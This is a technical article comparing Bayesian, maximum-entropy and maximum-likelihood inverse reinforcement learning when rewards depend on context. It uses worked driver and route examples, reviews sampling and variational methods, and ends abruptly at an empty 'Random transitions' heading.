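# Comparing Bayesian, maximum-entropy and maximum-likelihood inverse reinforcement learning when rewards depend on context

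## Inferring a reward that changes with context

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what someone wants from what they do. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward, a number that scores each situation and action, and looks for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. IRL starts with the behaviour and looks for the reward. Ng and Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) with two uses in mind: acquiring a skill from an expert and finding out what a natural system is optimising.

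Engineers use IRL largely because good rewards are hard to write by hand. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a car joining a congested motorway. It has to match the speed of the traffic while leaving a safe distance ahead and not cutting in on the car behind. A designer who rewards only speed would still have a lot of tuning to do, whereas recorded merges show how human drivers balance these goals. The largest published application known to Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, is in Google Maps, where a route-preference model with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million trips, improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

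Most IRL methods assume that the demonstrator pursues one reward throughout. But a driver may be right to go fast on an empty road at night and slowly past a school in the morning. A context is a circumstance that changes which behaviour is right, as the road and the time of day do here. An analyst who ignores context can recover a reward that does not fit the driver's behaviour at any time of day.

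### The decision problem and its inverse

The usual model of a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states s, a set of actions a, transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a) for the next state, a reward R(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The Markov assumption is that the current state contains everything relevant, so neither the next state nor the reward depends on how the agent got there.

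A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The Q-value of an action is the expected total reward from taking it now and following the policy afterwards:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Here the sum runs over next states, and V(s′) is the expected total reward from s′ onwards. The first term is the immediate reward and the second is the expected future reward. IRL is difficult in large part because behaviour reflects only the sum of these two terms.

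Arora and Doshi define the IRL problem as finding the reward that best explains a set of demonstrations, given an MDP without its reward. A demonstration, or trajectory, is a recorded sequence of states and actions. Analysts often simplify the problem by assuming the reward is linear, R(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + … + wₖφₖ(s, a). The features φ are measured properties, such as minutes saved or distance from a pedestrian, and the weights w are unknown.

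"Best explains" needs a theory of how rewards turn into actions. A perfect optimiser would nearly always take the same action in the same state, and people do not. A common remedy is the action-level model, in which the demonstrator chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β Q(s, a)). The inverse temperature β measures how sharply the demonstrator favours better actions, with zero meaning random choice. Taking the ratio of two such probabilities gives the relation on which the arithmetic below depends:

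ln [P(a | s) / P(b | s)] = β [Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)]

Observed log-odds thus reveal differences between Q-values, never the Q-values themselves.

Researchers interpret the randomness differently. Rawat and Rust point out that economists arrived at the same formula by assuming that people choose optimally using information the analyst lacks, whereas machine-learning researchers tend to treat the randomness as error or as a preference for varied behaviour. The economists' interpretation resembles a hidden context, but their standard model assumes that the missing information varies independently from one choice to the next. A context such as the hour of day pushes many choices in the same direction, which independent noise cannot reproduce.

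### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

If the demonstrator is a perfect optimiser, a constant reward, such as zero everywhere, explains any demonstration because it makes every policy optimal. Excluding constant rewards does not help much. A policy is optimal when no alternative action has a higher Q-value in any state, and each of these comparisons is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. The inequalities generally allow a region of rewards and provide no reason to prefer one over another.

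Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two kinds of this ambiguity. They regard the first as superficial, because adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by a positive number, changes no optimal policy in any environment. For example, state rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) are the same incentives in different units. Amin and Singh also set aside the constant reward as a trivial case that no experiment can exclude. The second kind comes from a lack of evidence, since behaviour in one environment may be optimal under two rewards that would lead to different behaviour in another. Observing behaviour in more environments can resolve this second kind.

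Noisy demonstrators are more informative, since the frequency of a worse action indicates how much worse it is. A constant reward now predicts an even split between actions, and data can refute that. But the ambiguity survives in another form. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study a version of the action-level model in which the Q-values allow for the demonstrator's own later randomness. They prove that one can choose any function v(s) at all and construct a reward that produces the observed policy exactly:

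R(s, a) = (1/β) ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

With n states and k actions, there are nk unknown rewards. The action probabilities in each state must sum to one, so a policy provides only n(k − 1) independent numbers. This leaves n rewards undetermined, one for each state.

Setting v to zero gives the member of the family R = (1/β) ln π, which Rawat and Rust call a trivial estimator. It relabels the observed choice probabilities as rewards, so it fits the data perfectly. But its immediate reward also includes everything the demonstrator expected from the future. If the transitions change, for example because a road closes, its predictions can be wrong despite the perfect fit to the original data.

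How much this matters depends on how the reward will be used. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an analyst who only wants a good policy needs only a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one. Someone who wants to use the reward to explain motives, or to apply it in a new environment, needs a closer match to the true reward.

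### Contexts, recorded and hidden

Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015) introduced the contextual MDP, the formal model this subject relies on, in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*. It is a family of MDPs with the same states and actions, in which each context c has its own transition probabilities T_c and reward R_c. One could instead add the context to the state to form a single, larger MDP. Hallak and colleagues object that, when the context is fixed during an episode, the larger MDP contains blocks of states with no transitions between them, and that separate models are more compact.

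Inference is easiest when the data record the context and the context stays fixed within each episode. Belogolovsky, Korsunsky and colleagues (2019) use sepsis treatment as their example in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs*. The state includes heart rate and blood pressure, which change during treatment, and the context includes age and weight, which do not. The reward, R_c(s) = f(c) · φ(s), is linear in the features φ(s), with weights f(c) that depend on the context. If there are few contexts and many demonstrations of each, an analyst can fit a separate reward for each context. This does not work when there are nearly as many contexts as patients, so the analyst has to learn f well enough to apply it to a patient outside the data.

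A fixed context may also be missing from the record. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, imagine doctors who always give treatment A to patients with low blood pressure, a quarter of all patients, and treatment B to everyone else. Every decision is correct. If blood pressure is missing from the data, a conventional fit would imply that B is the better treatment and that 25% of the doctors act suboptimally. But the data are equally consistent with every doctor being right and the record being incomplete. Benac and colleagues acknowledge that choosing between these explanations depends on prior belief about whether to trust the data collection or the doctors.

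In other tasks the context switches within an episode. A teleoperated robot arm, for example, reaches, grasps and places within one demonstration, so a single label would be wrong for most of the recording. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, treat each of these goals as a separate reward and try to infer which one is active at each step. The cause of the switches also matters. *Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Discrete Markovian Context Evolution* (2022) distinguishes a context that evolves by its own Markov chain from one whose changes depend on the state or the action. In either case the reward varies over time, which worsens the ambiguity already described. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that this ambiguity can then arise at every time step.

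Finally, the reward may depend on earlier events. In one of the test tasks in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024), an agent has to deliver coffee to an office. Entering the office earns a reward only if the agent has coffee, though its position and action are the same either way. This breaks the Markov assumption, and enlarging the state restores it. The paper does this with a reward machine, a finite-state machine whose state changes when relevant events occur. Pairing the machine's state with the agent's position gives an ordinary MDP, in which the agent is in different states with and without coffee, even at the same position. The demonstrations must then include the history of events up to each action.

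Enlarging the state to include history adds fewer states when the analyst knows which parts of the history matter. Tracking those parts with a three-state machine triples the number of states. In a maze with 127 positions, recording the last two positions gives 127² = 16,129 states, as Sheng and colleagues calculate for an earlier method.

That maze also shows how the cases overlap. Ten water-restricted mice explored it in darkness for seven hours, and its single water port gave a drink at most once every 90 seconds. Sheng and colleagues infer three goals from the recordings, which they name water, home and explore. The goals are not in the recordings and switch within an episode. The value of returning to the port also depends on when the mouse last drank. In a simulated grid, Sheng and colleagues make the dependence on history explicit. The probability that the agent abandons its goal rises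 by 0.15 with each barrier it meets, up to 0.9, and the data do not include the barrier count.

### Changed rewards and changed transitions

A context can alter the reward, the transitions or both. Hallak and colleagues defined the general case but analyzed only the one in which the transitions vary and the reward stays the same. This kind of variation helps IRL. Cao and colleagues prove that observing an agent with the same reward under two sufficiently different transition laws identifies that reward up to an added constant, provided that β is known. The immediate reward stays the same while the future term in the Q-value changes, so the two can be separated. When only the transitions vary, an analyst should fit one reward to all the demonstrations, using each context's own transitions.

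A context that changes the reward offers no such help. Each new context has its own unknown and ambiguous reward, and data from one context is informative about another only if the analyst assumes some link between them. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) proposes a plausible link, in which the reward weights stay the same and the context changes the features. For example, a person in a kitchen may always value safety over speed, but the robot's distance from the stove matters only when the stove is hot. When it is cold, two steps away and ten steps away count as equal. Where this assumption holds, it greatly reduces the data needed, although the twelve participants in the paper's study differed in how they wanted context to matter.

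### Twenty choices by one driver

A small example shows the error that comes from ignoring context. A driver repeatedly chooses between fast and slow, and picks fast in 1 of 10 recorded choices during school hours and in 8 of 10 at night. We assume that the choice has no effect on what happens next, so the future term is equal for both actions and cancels. The difference in Q-values is then the difference in rewards, d = R(fast) − R(slow). We set β to 1.

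The action-level model gives P(fast) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d is the reward difference. For k fast choices out of n, the log-likelihood is k ln P(fast) + (n − k) ln P(slow). It peaks where P(fast) equals the observed share k/n, which gives d = ln [k / (n − k)]. Pooling means fitting one reward to all twenty choices, ignoring the hour.

| Fit | Fast | Slow | Reward difference d | Predicted share fast | Log-likelihood |
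|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 9 | 11 | ln(9/11) = −0.20 | 45% | 9 ln 0.45 + 11 ln 0.55 = −13.76 |
| School hours alone | 1 | 9 | ln(1/9) = −2.20 | 10% | 1 ln 0.10 + 9 ln 0.90 = −3.25 |
| Night alone | 8 | 2 | ln(8/2) = 1.39 | 80% | 8 ln 0.80 + 2 ln 0.20 = −5.00 |

The pooled reward describes a driver who is almost indifferent to speed and goes fast 45% of the time at any hour, and no such driver appears in the data. Fitting the two contexts separately raises the total log-likelihood from −13.76 to −8.25, which makes the recorded choices about 247 times as probable. Separate fits can never do worse on the data used to fit them, because the two rewards can be equal, but a gain this large from one extra parameter is hard to dismiss, even with only twenty observations.

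More data of the same kind would not correct the pooled fit. Ten thousand choices in the same proportions would give −0.20 again, with more confidence. This estimate is also not a stable average of the driver's two attitudes, because it depends on how many choices were recorded in each context. If the recording had covered 100 choices in school hours and 10 at night, at the same rates, the pooled estimate would be ln(18/92) = −1.63, even though the driver's attitudes would be the same.

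The separate fits give only the difference in reward between fast and slow within each context, so they cannot show whether the driver enjoys nights more than mornings. The differences also depend on β, and if β were 2, the same choices would imply −1.10 and 0.69.

The inferred reward also depends on what the analyst assumes about the future. Suppose that speed is worth 1.39 at every hour, but that in school hours a fast choice has a probability of about 0.36 of leading to a penalty of 10. The expected loss of roughly 3.6 lowers the difference in Q-values to −2.20, and the driver behaves exactly as recorded even though the reward never changes. An analyst who doesn't know the transitions therefore cannot tell from choice counts whether the driver cares about children or fears the police.

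Without the hour, the data contain only nine fast choices out of twenty. In a shuffled list, the twenty choices would look just like the indifferent driver's, but if they are grouped into two trips of ten, the contrast between a slow trip and a fast one can still be detected.

Ten choices is also a small sample. If the demonstrator had made two fast choices in school hours instead of one, that estimate would have been −1.39 instead of −2.20. From such a record, Bayesian IRL returns a probability distribution over rewards. Maximum-entropy IRL returns the reward weights that produce the highest-entropy policy matching the demonstrator's feature expectations (the expected discounted total of each feature). Maximum-likelihood IRL returns the single reward that makes the recorded choices most probable.

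## Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

Bayesian IRL starts with a prior, a distribution over rewards that describes how plausible each one is before any demonstrations. Conditioning on the demonstrations gives a posterior, which assigns high probability to rewards that were plausible under the prior and predict the recorded choices well. Ramachandran and Amir introduced the method in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007). It does not require a complete policy or an infallible demonstrator.

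### The model and its sampler

By Bayes' theorem, the posterior for a reward R given demonstrations D is

P(R | D) ∝ P(R) × ∏ [exp(β Q\*(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q\*(s, b))]

The product runs over the recorded state-action pairs and the sum runs over the actions b available in each state, so each factor is the probability of choosing the recorded action in that state. Q\*(s, a) is the optimal Q-value under R, which is calculated as if every later choice were optimal. The modelled demonstrator therefore makes occasional mistakes but plans as if it will make no more.

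Multiplying the factors assumes that the choices are independent given the reward. Ramachandran and Amir also assume a stationary policy, one that does not change over time. A driver who slows down during school hours violates this assumption unless the state includes the hour or the analyst fits each context separately.

The missing constant of proportionality is an integral over every possible reward, which is rarely feasible to compute. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) avoids it by moving through the space of rewards in such a way that the time spent near each reward is proportional to its posterior probability. Ramachandran and Amir's sampler, PolicyWalk, moves on a grid of reward vectors with spacing δ:

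1. Start from a random reward vector R and solve the MDP for its optimal policy.
2. Propose a neighbour R′ by raising or lowering the reward of one randomly chosen state by δ.
3. Check whether the current policy is still optimal under R′. If not, solve the MDP again, starting from the old policy.
4. Divide the posterior density of R′ by that of R. Move to R′ with a probability equal to this ratio, or with certainty if it exceeds 1. Otherwise stay at R.
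5. Return to step 2. After many rounds, the average of the vectors visited estimates the posterior mean.

The unknown constant cancels in step 4. Step 3 takes the most computation because the likelihood depends on optimal Q-values, which depend on the whole reward vector. Starting from the old policy helps, since neighbouring rewards usually have similar optimal policies, but a run may still need thousands of proposals.

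Ramachandran and Amir prove that, with a uniform prior over the rewards of N states, the chain comes within ε of the posterior in on the order of N² log(1/ε) steps if the largest allowed reward shrinks in proportion to 1/N. They regard this condition as harmless because one can rescale the rewards afterwards. But shrinking the rewards while β stays fixed means assuming a noisier demonstrator. Under the proof's bounds, the log-likelihood varies by at most a constant, so the guarantee covers only posteriors fairly close to the prior.

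### What the prior contributes

A uniform prior between two bounds suits an analyst who knows only the range of the rewards. Ramachandran and Amir recommend a Gaussian or Laplacian prior centred on zero when most states probably have negligible rewards, and a Beta prior with peaks at both ends of the range when a few goal states have high rewards and the rest have low ones. A prior can also encode correlations between the rewards of neighbouring states. In simulated adventure games, where similar states tend to have similar rewards, such a prior recovered the rewards more accurately than a uniform or Gaussian one.

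The driver's choices show how much a prior can matter. Let the reward difference d = R(fast) − R(slow) have a standard normal prior, with β still equal to 1. Up to a constant, the log-posterior is the log-likelihood minus d²/2. For k fast choices out of n, setting its derivative to zero gives the MAP estimate, the reward with the highest posterior density:

k − n P(fast) = d

The left side is the observed number of fast choices minus the predicted number. Without a prior, the right side would be zero and the two numbers would be equal. For one fast choice in ten, the solution is d = −1.24, at which the model predicts 2.24 fast choices. The prior moves the estimate more than two-fifths of the way to zero from −2.20, its value without the prior.

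| Record | Estimate without a prior | MAP | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School hours, 1 fast and 9 slow | −2.20 | −1.24 | −1.30 | 0.62 |
| School hours, if all 10 were slow | −∞ | −1.63 | −1.71 | 0.66 |
| Night, 8 fast and 2 slow | 1.39 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| No choices recorded | undefined | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A prior is most useful in the second row, where the driver never goes fast. Every decrease in d then improves the fit, so maximum likelihood has no finite estimate. Adding a prior makes the estimate finite, but the prior mostly determines its size. Widening the prior's standard deviation from 1 to 10 moves the all-slow estimate from −1.63 to about −5.2, but moves the one-fast-choice estimate only to −2.17. More data also reduces the prior's influence, and 10 fast choices in 100 would give −1.99.

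Unlike a normal prior, a Laplacian prior pulls estimates towards zero with the same strength at every distance. With a density proportional to exp(−|d|), the school-hours MAP is −1.39. For the pooled record of nine fast choices in twenty, the MAP is exactly zero, compared with −0.17 under the normal prior. A Laplacian prior therefore suits an analyst who expects many features not to matter at all. With a uniform prior, the MAP equals the maximum-likelihood estimate unless that estimate lies outside the prior's bounds, in which case the MAP is at a bound.

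No prior removes the ambiguity of IRL. The standard normal prior on d follows from independent normal priors on R(fast) and R(slow), each with variance 1/2, and the MAP values of these two rewards are −0.62 and 0.62. But the driver's choices depend only on d, and the posterior for the sum of the two rewards is the same as its prior, however long the recording. The symmetric split around zero therefore comes from the analyst's assumption and not from the driver's choices.

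The results also depend on β and the width of the prior, which analysts often fix by hand. *Hierarchical Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2015) puts priors on both and estimates them along with the reward.

### Contexts and states without demonstrations

Suppose the analyst also wants to know how the driver would behave in heavy rain, which the recording does not include. If the prior treats contexts as independent, the posterior for rain is the same as the prior. Its central 95% runs from −1.96 to 1.96, which corresponds to going fast between 12% and 88% of the time. The point estimate alone is zero, which would describe an indifferent driver. A driver who had split 1,000 choices in the rain evenly would also have an estimate of zero, but with a standard deviation of 0.06. With a prior that links contexts, the school-hours and night choices would narrow the range for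 rain.

An unvisited state within a demonstrated context can still be informative, because the demonstrator may have avoided it on purpose. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) tests this on a 3×3 grid where the square between the start and the goal has a reward of −30. The demonstrations never enter that square, yet the posterior gives it a strongly negative reward, since a demonstrator who did not mind it would have taken the direct route. This inference needs the transition probabilities, and a method that ignores them estimates the square's reward to be no lower than that of most others. The posterior also allows the goal to have a mildly negative reward, because a demonstrator might head for the exit to escape something worse.

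### Choosing a single reward

The analyst often has to report a single reward, and the right estimate depends on which errors matter. The posterior mean minimises the expected squared error, and the median minimises the expected absolute error. The MAP estimate suits someone who wants the most probable reward and does not care how large the error is if it is wrong. Ramachandran and Amir prefer the mean, because IRL posteriors typically have several peaks and the highest may not be representative of the whole distribution.

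They also prove that the optimal policy for the posterior mean reward has the smallest expected value loss, which is the true reward lost by acting on the inferred one. For a fixed policy, the expected total reward is a sum of the state rewards, weighted by the expected discounted number of visits to each state. Averaging this total over the posterior therefore gives the same value as computing it under the mean reward. The analyst can solve one MDP instead of comparing policies across thousands of sampled rewards.

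Choi and Kim challenge the use of the posterior mean in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2011). Their counterexample is a chain of five states, s₁ to s₅, with a discount factor of 0.9. The first action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the second always returns to s₁. The true rewards are 0.1 in s₁, 1 in s₅ and 0 in the other three states, so the first action is optimal everywhere, and the demonstrations show it in every state. The analyst knows the three zero rewards and has to infer the other two. Each of these two has a normal prior with a standard deviation of 1, centred on its true value and restricted to the range from 0 to 1.

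The optimal policy for the posterior mean nevertheless takes the wrong action in s₁, choosing to return to s₁ instead of trying to move right. With a uniform prior, it also takes the wrong action in s₂. The MAP estimate gives the correct policy in both cases.

If a move off either end leaves the agent where it is, the first action is optimal in every state only when R(s₅) is at least 3.88 times R(s₁). The true ratio is 10. But a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 is nearly flat over an interval of length 1, so restricting the prior to that interval moves its means to 0.47 for s₁ and 0.54 for s₅. Their ratio is about 1.15, below the 3.88 needed. The prior's peak, unlike its mean, is at the true rewards, which gives the MAP estimate an advantage in this version of the example, though not in the one with a uniform prior.

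The likelihood also contributes to this result. The rewards that make a given policy optimal form a convex region, so an average of rewards inside it stays inside. The posterior mean leaves the region only because the action-level model gives some probability to rewards under which the demonstrator was making mistakes. Choi and Kim conclude that the mean is vulnerable to infinitely many inconsistent rewards. However, if mistakes are possible, those rewards should get some weight, and returning to s₁ is the best action on average over the posterior. The demonstrations in the chain contain no mistakes, and a high enough β would bring the mean back into the region. The example is therefore better evidence against a mismatched prior and β than against averaging.

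### Acting cautiously

Averaging is also only one way to use a posterior. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, choose the policy that maximises

λ × expected return + (1 − λ) × CVaR

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return in the worst cases, for example under the worst 5% of rewards in the posterior. Setting λ to 1 gives the optimal policy for the mean reward, and setting it to 0 gives the policy that maximizes CVaR alone.

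Suppose an engineer has to set a car's speed on the driver's behalf, scoring slow as 0 and fast as d. At night, the posterior mean of d is 0.94 and the worst 5% of the posterior averages about −0.22, so fast is better unless λ is below 0.19. In the rain, where there are no demonstrations, the mean is 0 and the worst 5% averages −2.06, so slow is better for every λ below 1. If there were instead a thousand demonstrations in the rain, split evenly between slow and fast, the mean would still be 0 but the worst 5% would average only about −0.13, so the choice of speed would matter little.

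The engineer also has to decide what to be cautious about. In one of Brown and colleagues' tests, a single demonstration crosses white squares and avoids red ones, so the penalty for red remains uncertain. From a corner with no demonstrations, the policy for the mean reward takes a shortcut through red. A policy that maximises the worst-case margin over the demonstrator avoids red. But a policy that maximises the worst-case total return crosses a red square, because under some plausible rewards white squares also carry a penalty, so a long detour lowers the return.

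### Faster inference

An analyst who needs only the MAP estimate can search for it by gradient ascent on the posterior, since Choi and Kim show that optimal Q-values are differentiable in the reward almost everywhere. Their algorithm stores the region of rewards for which each policy is optimal, so it plans again only when a new reward falls outside every stored region. The ascent may stop at a local peak, and it gives no measure of uncertainty. Choi and Kim also recast several non-Bayesian algorithms as MAP estimation.

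Michini and How (2012), in *Improving the efficiency of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning*, kept the PolicyWalk sampler but focused it on states similar to those in the demonstrations. Michini (2013), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Reward Learning from Demonstration*, uses a grid of five rooms and 225 states to explain why this helps. In rooms without demonstrations, changing a reward hardly affects the posterior, so PolicyWalk accepts nearly every proposal and the estimates keep changing. A cooling schedule, which increasingly favours high-probability rewards, made convergence about three times as fast. Adding the focus on relevant states made it about ten times as fast and halved the number of demonstrated actions that disagreed with the inferred policy.

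Michini's version makes these gains by giving up an accurate posterior. The chain's wandering represents uncertainty about rewards in the other rooms, but Michini's version largely leaves those rewards at their initial values. Its cooled samples also no longer follow the posterior. The method suits someone who wants a good policy near the demonstrations, but not someone who needs to know which rewards the demonstrations leave uncertain.

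ValueWalk, the 2024 sampler of Bajgar and colleagues, avoids the planning step by working backwards. It proposes Q-values and computes the rewards they imply:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

For instance, if an action has a proposed Q-value of 5 and leads to a state whose best action has a Q-value of 4, then with γ = 0.9 its reward is 5 − 3.6 = 1.4. The Q-values determine the likelihood and the rewards determine the prior, with a correction for the change of variables. The calculation is also easy to differentiate, so ValueWalk can use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which follows the gradient to make distant proposals that are still likely to be accepted. On the 3×3 grid its samples matched PolicyWalk's. The time needed per effective sample, which discounts samples that largely repeat one another, grew much more slowly with the number of states:

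| States | PolicyWalk | PolicyWalk with HMC | ValueWalk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.86 s | 0.80 s | 0.20 s |
| 36 | 9.00 s | 4.18 s | 0.71 s |
| 144 | 246.43 s | 18.44 s | 0.77 s |

At 144 states, ValueWalk is 320 times as fast as the original sampler, and the middle column shows that HMC accounts for only part of the gain. Other samplers still plan repeatedly. *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mandyam, Li and colleagues, 2023) solves a set of training tasks with known rewards and uses them to estimate the likelihood. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) handles an unknown number of reward types with a sampler that runs in parallel because each sample requires planning.

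Even ValueWalk took 2 to 19 hours on three simulated control tasks, compared with one to five minutes for a variational method. Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation, searching a simple family of distributions for the member closest to the posterior. AVRIL, introduced in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021), trains two neural networks together, one that outputs a mean and variance for each reward and one that outputs Q-values. The training objective favours accurate prediction of the demonstrated actions, penalises departures from the prior, and includes a weighted term to keep the two networks consistent.

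AVRIL has only one estimate of each Q-value, and tying the rewards to it makes them look more certain than they are. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on 100 random 8×8 grids, where AVRIL's 90% intervals contained the true reward in only 52% of states. The paper's method, QVIRL, learns a joint distribution over the optimal Q-values and derives the rewards from it. Its intervals contained the true reward in 90% of states, against 89% for ValueWalk. QVIRL is also the first Bayesian IRL method to learn from raw pixels. It scored 19.7 on the Atari game Pong, close to the 20.0 of a strong method that learns only a point estimate.

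Good uncertainty estimates also help an analyst decide which demonstration to request next. In the grid experiments, choosing starting states by QVIRL's uncertainty worked nearly as well as choosing them by ValueWalk's, but AVRIL stopped improving after ten requests. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) had already rejected AVRIL's estimates as too unreliable for this purpose.

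QVIRL's approximation is less convincing for cautious decisions. The 2026 experiments scored policies under ValueWalk's posterior. The scores were scaled so that, under the true reward, a random policy earns 0 and the optimal policy earns 100. With ValueWalk, switching from the mean-reward policy to one that maximises the worst 10% of outcomes raised the worst-case score from 59.9 to 62.1 and lowered the expected score from 112.1 to 107.7. With QVIRL, the same switch lowered the expected score from 106.4 to 89.6 and raised the worst-case score only from 49.0 to 49.7, a gain well within the margin of error. ValueWalk is the safer choice when the problem is small enough to sample and the worst cases matter.

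## Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

In maximum-entropy IRL, the analyst chooses some features, measures how much of each the demonstrator accumulates per trajectory on average, and looks for a probability distribution over trajectories with the same averages. Many distributions qualify, so the method takes the one with the highest entropy, which is the most random. This calculation also gives the reward weights. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues introduced the method in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008).

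### From matched features to a reward

Let f(τ) be the total of each feature along a trajectory τ, and let f̃ be the average of these totals over the demonstrations. The constraint is

Σ P(τ) f(τ) = f̃

If the true reward is linear in the features, any distribution that meets this constraint earns the same expected reward as the demonstrator, whatever the true weights are. Ziebart and colleagues took this result from Abbeel and Ng, who did not settle which matching distribution to use.

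The entropy, −Σ P(τ) ln P(τ), is highest when all trajectories are equally likely. Maximising it under the constraint gives a distribution with no preferences beyond those the feature averages require. The standard technique attaches a multiplier to each constraint, here w for the features and λ for the requirement that probabilities sum to one. Setting the derivative with respect to each P(τ) to zero gives

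−ln P(τ) − 1 + w · f(τ) + λ = 0

and therefore

P(τ) = exp(w · f(τ)) / Z(w)

where Z(w) is the sum of exp(w · f(τ)) over all trajectories. Since w · f(τ) is the total reward of τ under a linear reward with weights w, the multipliers are the reward weights. This is the trajectory-level model. Each extra unit of total reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely, and trajectories with equal totals are equally likely, however many choices they involve. There is no separate β, because a more consistent demonstrator simply produces larger weights.

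To find the weights, the analyst maximises w · f̃ − ln Z(w), which is the average log-likelihood of the demonstrations. The derivative of ln Z(w) is the expected feature total, so the gradient is the observed total minus the expected one:

f̃ − Σ P(τ) f(τ)

The gradient is zero exactly when the features match. The function is also concave, so gradient ascent cannot get stuck at a local peak.

If the only feature equals 1 for a fast choice, the constraint for the driver in school hours is P(fast) = 0.1 and the weight is −2.20, the same as the maximum-likelihood estimate. Pooling the two contexts changes the constraint to P(fast) = 0.45. The most random driver with that average chooses fast with the same probability in both contexts, so the weight is ln(0.45/0.55) = −0.20, a slight preference for going slow, as in the earlier pooled fit.

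Exact matching is too strict for a small sample. If the driver never goes fast, the constraint is P(fast) = 0 and the weight diverges. Ziebart and colleagues point out that allowing a bounded error in each feature average amounts to penalising the absolute size of its weight. This is MAP estimation with a Laplacian prior. With a tolerance of 0.1, P(fast) in the school-hours model can be as high as 20%. Within that limit, entropy is highest at 20%, which gives a weight of −1.39, the Laplacian MAP estimate from the previous section.

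The entropy principle selects one distribution over trajectories, but more than one reward can produce that distribution. For example, if all trajectories have the same length and there is one feature for each state, adding a constant to every weight does not change the probability of any trajectory. The weights are unique only if no combination of features has the same total on every trajectory.

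### The 2008 algorithm

The number of trajectories grows exponentially with their length. A route with 20 two-way junctions already has over a million. The algorithm avoids listing them by working state by state:

1. Backward pass. Set Z(s) = 1 in the terminal states. Moving backwards, compute Z(s, a) = exp(R(s)) Σ T(s′ | s, a) Z(s′) for each action, and add these up over the actions to get Z(s).
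2. Action probabilities. Set P(a | s) = Z(s, a) / Z(s).
3. Forward pass. Begin with the starting state and apply the action and transition probabilities one step at a time. Adding up each state's probabilities over time gives D(s), its expected number of visits.
4. Update. Add η [f̃ − Σ D(s) φ(s)] to w, where η is the step size, and return to step 1 until the gradient is close to zero.

Z(s) is the combined weight of every way to finish from s, so an action is likely if it leads to many good continuations.

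Suppose a driver crossing town first chooses to go north or south. In the north, the driver then chooses between School Street and the ring road, and in the south, between the canal and the bridge. The only feature equals 1 on School Street and 0 elsewhere. The driver took School Street on one trip in ten, so the feature's average over the observed trips is f̃ = 0.1.

With w = 0, all four routes have the same probability, so the expected feature total is 0.25. The gradient is 0.1 − 0.25 = −0.15, and a step size of 4 moves the weight to −0.6. The table shows the passes before this step, after it and at convergence.

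| | w = 0 | w = −0.6 | w = −1.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z on School Street | 1 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| Z in the north | 2 | 1.55 | 1.33 |
| Z in the south | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Probability of going north | 50% | 44% | 40% |
| Probability of School Street from the north | 50% | 35% | 25% |
| Expected feature total | 0.25 | 0.155 | 0.10 |
| Gradient | −0.15 | −0.055 | 0 |

The probability of going north falls even though the feature is zero there, because the backward pass carries the penalty for School Street back to the first junction. But the model matches the observed trips only on its features. If the other nine trips all went south, the fitted model would still give going north a probability of 40%. Correcting this would require a second feature, for going north.

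The backward pass can also fail when trajectories have no maximum length. Suppose the driver can always continue in two ways and each step has a reward of −0.5. The number of unfinished trajectories doubles at every step, while the weight of each is multiplied by 0.61. Their combined weight grows by 21% per step, so Z is infinite even though every reward is negative.

Ziebart and colleagues applied the method to about 13,000 trips by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, recorded over 12 weeks at all times of day. Their road network had over 300,000 states, and the reward had 22 features, such as miles of each road type and the number of left turns. To save computing time, they normalised over a fixed set of reasonably good routes instead of all possible ones. The destination acts as a recorded context that changes the MDP, but they assumed that the reward weights do not depend on it, so they could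 learn one reward from all the trips. They also pooled drivers and times of day, so the learned reward reflects a collective preference that may not describe any one driver at any one time.

### Random transitions

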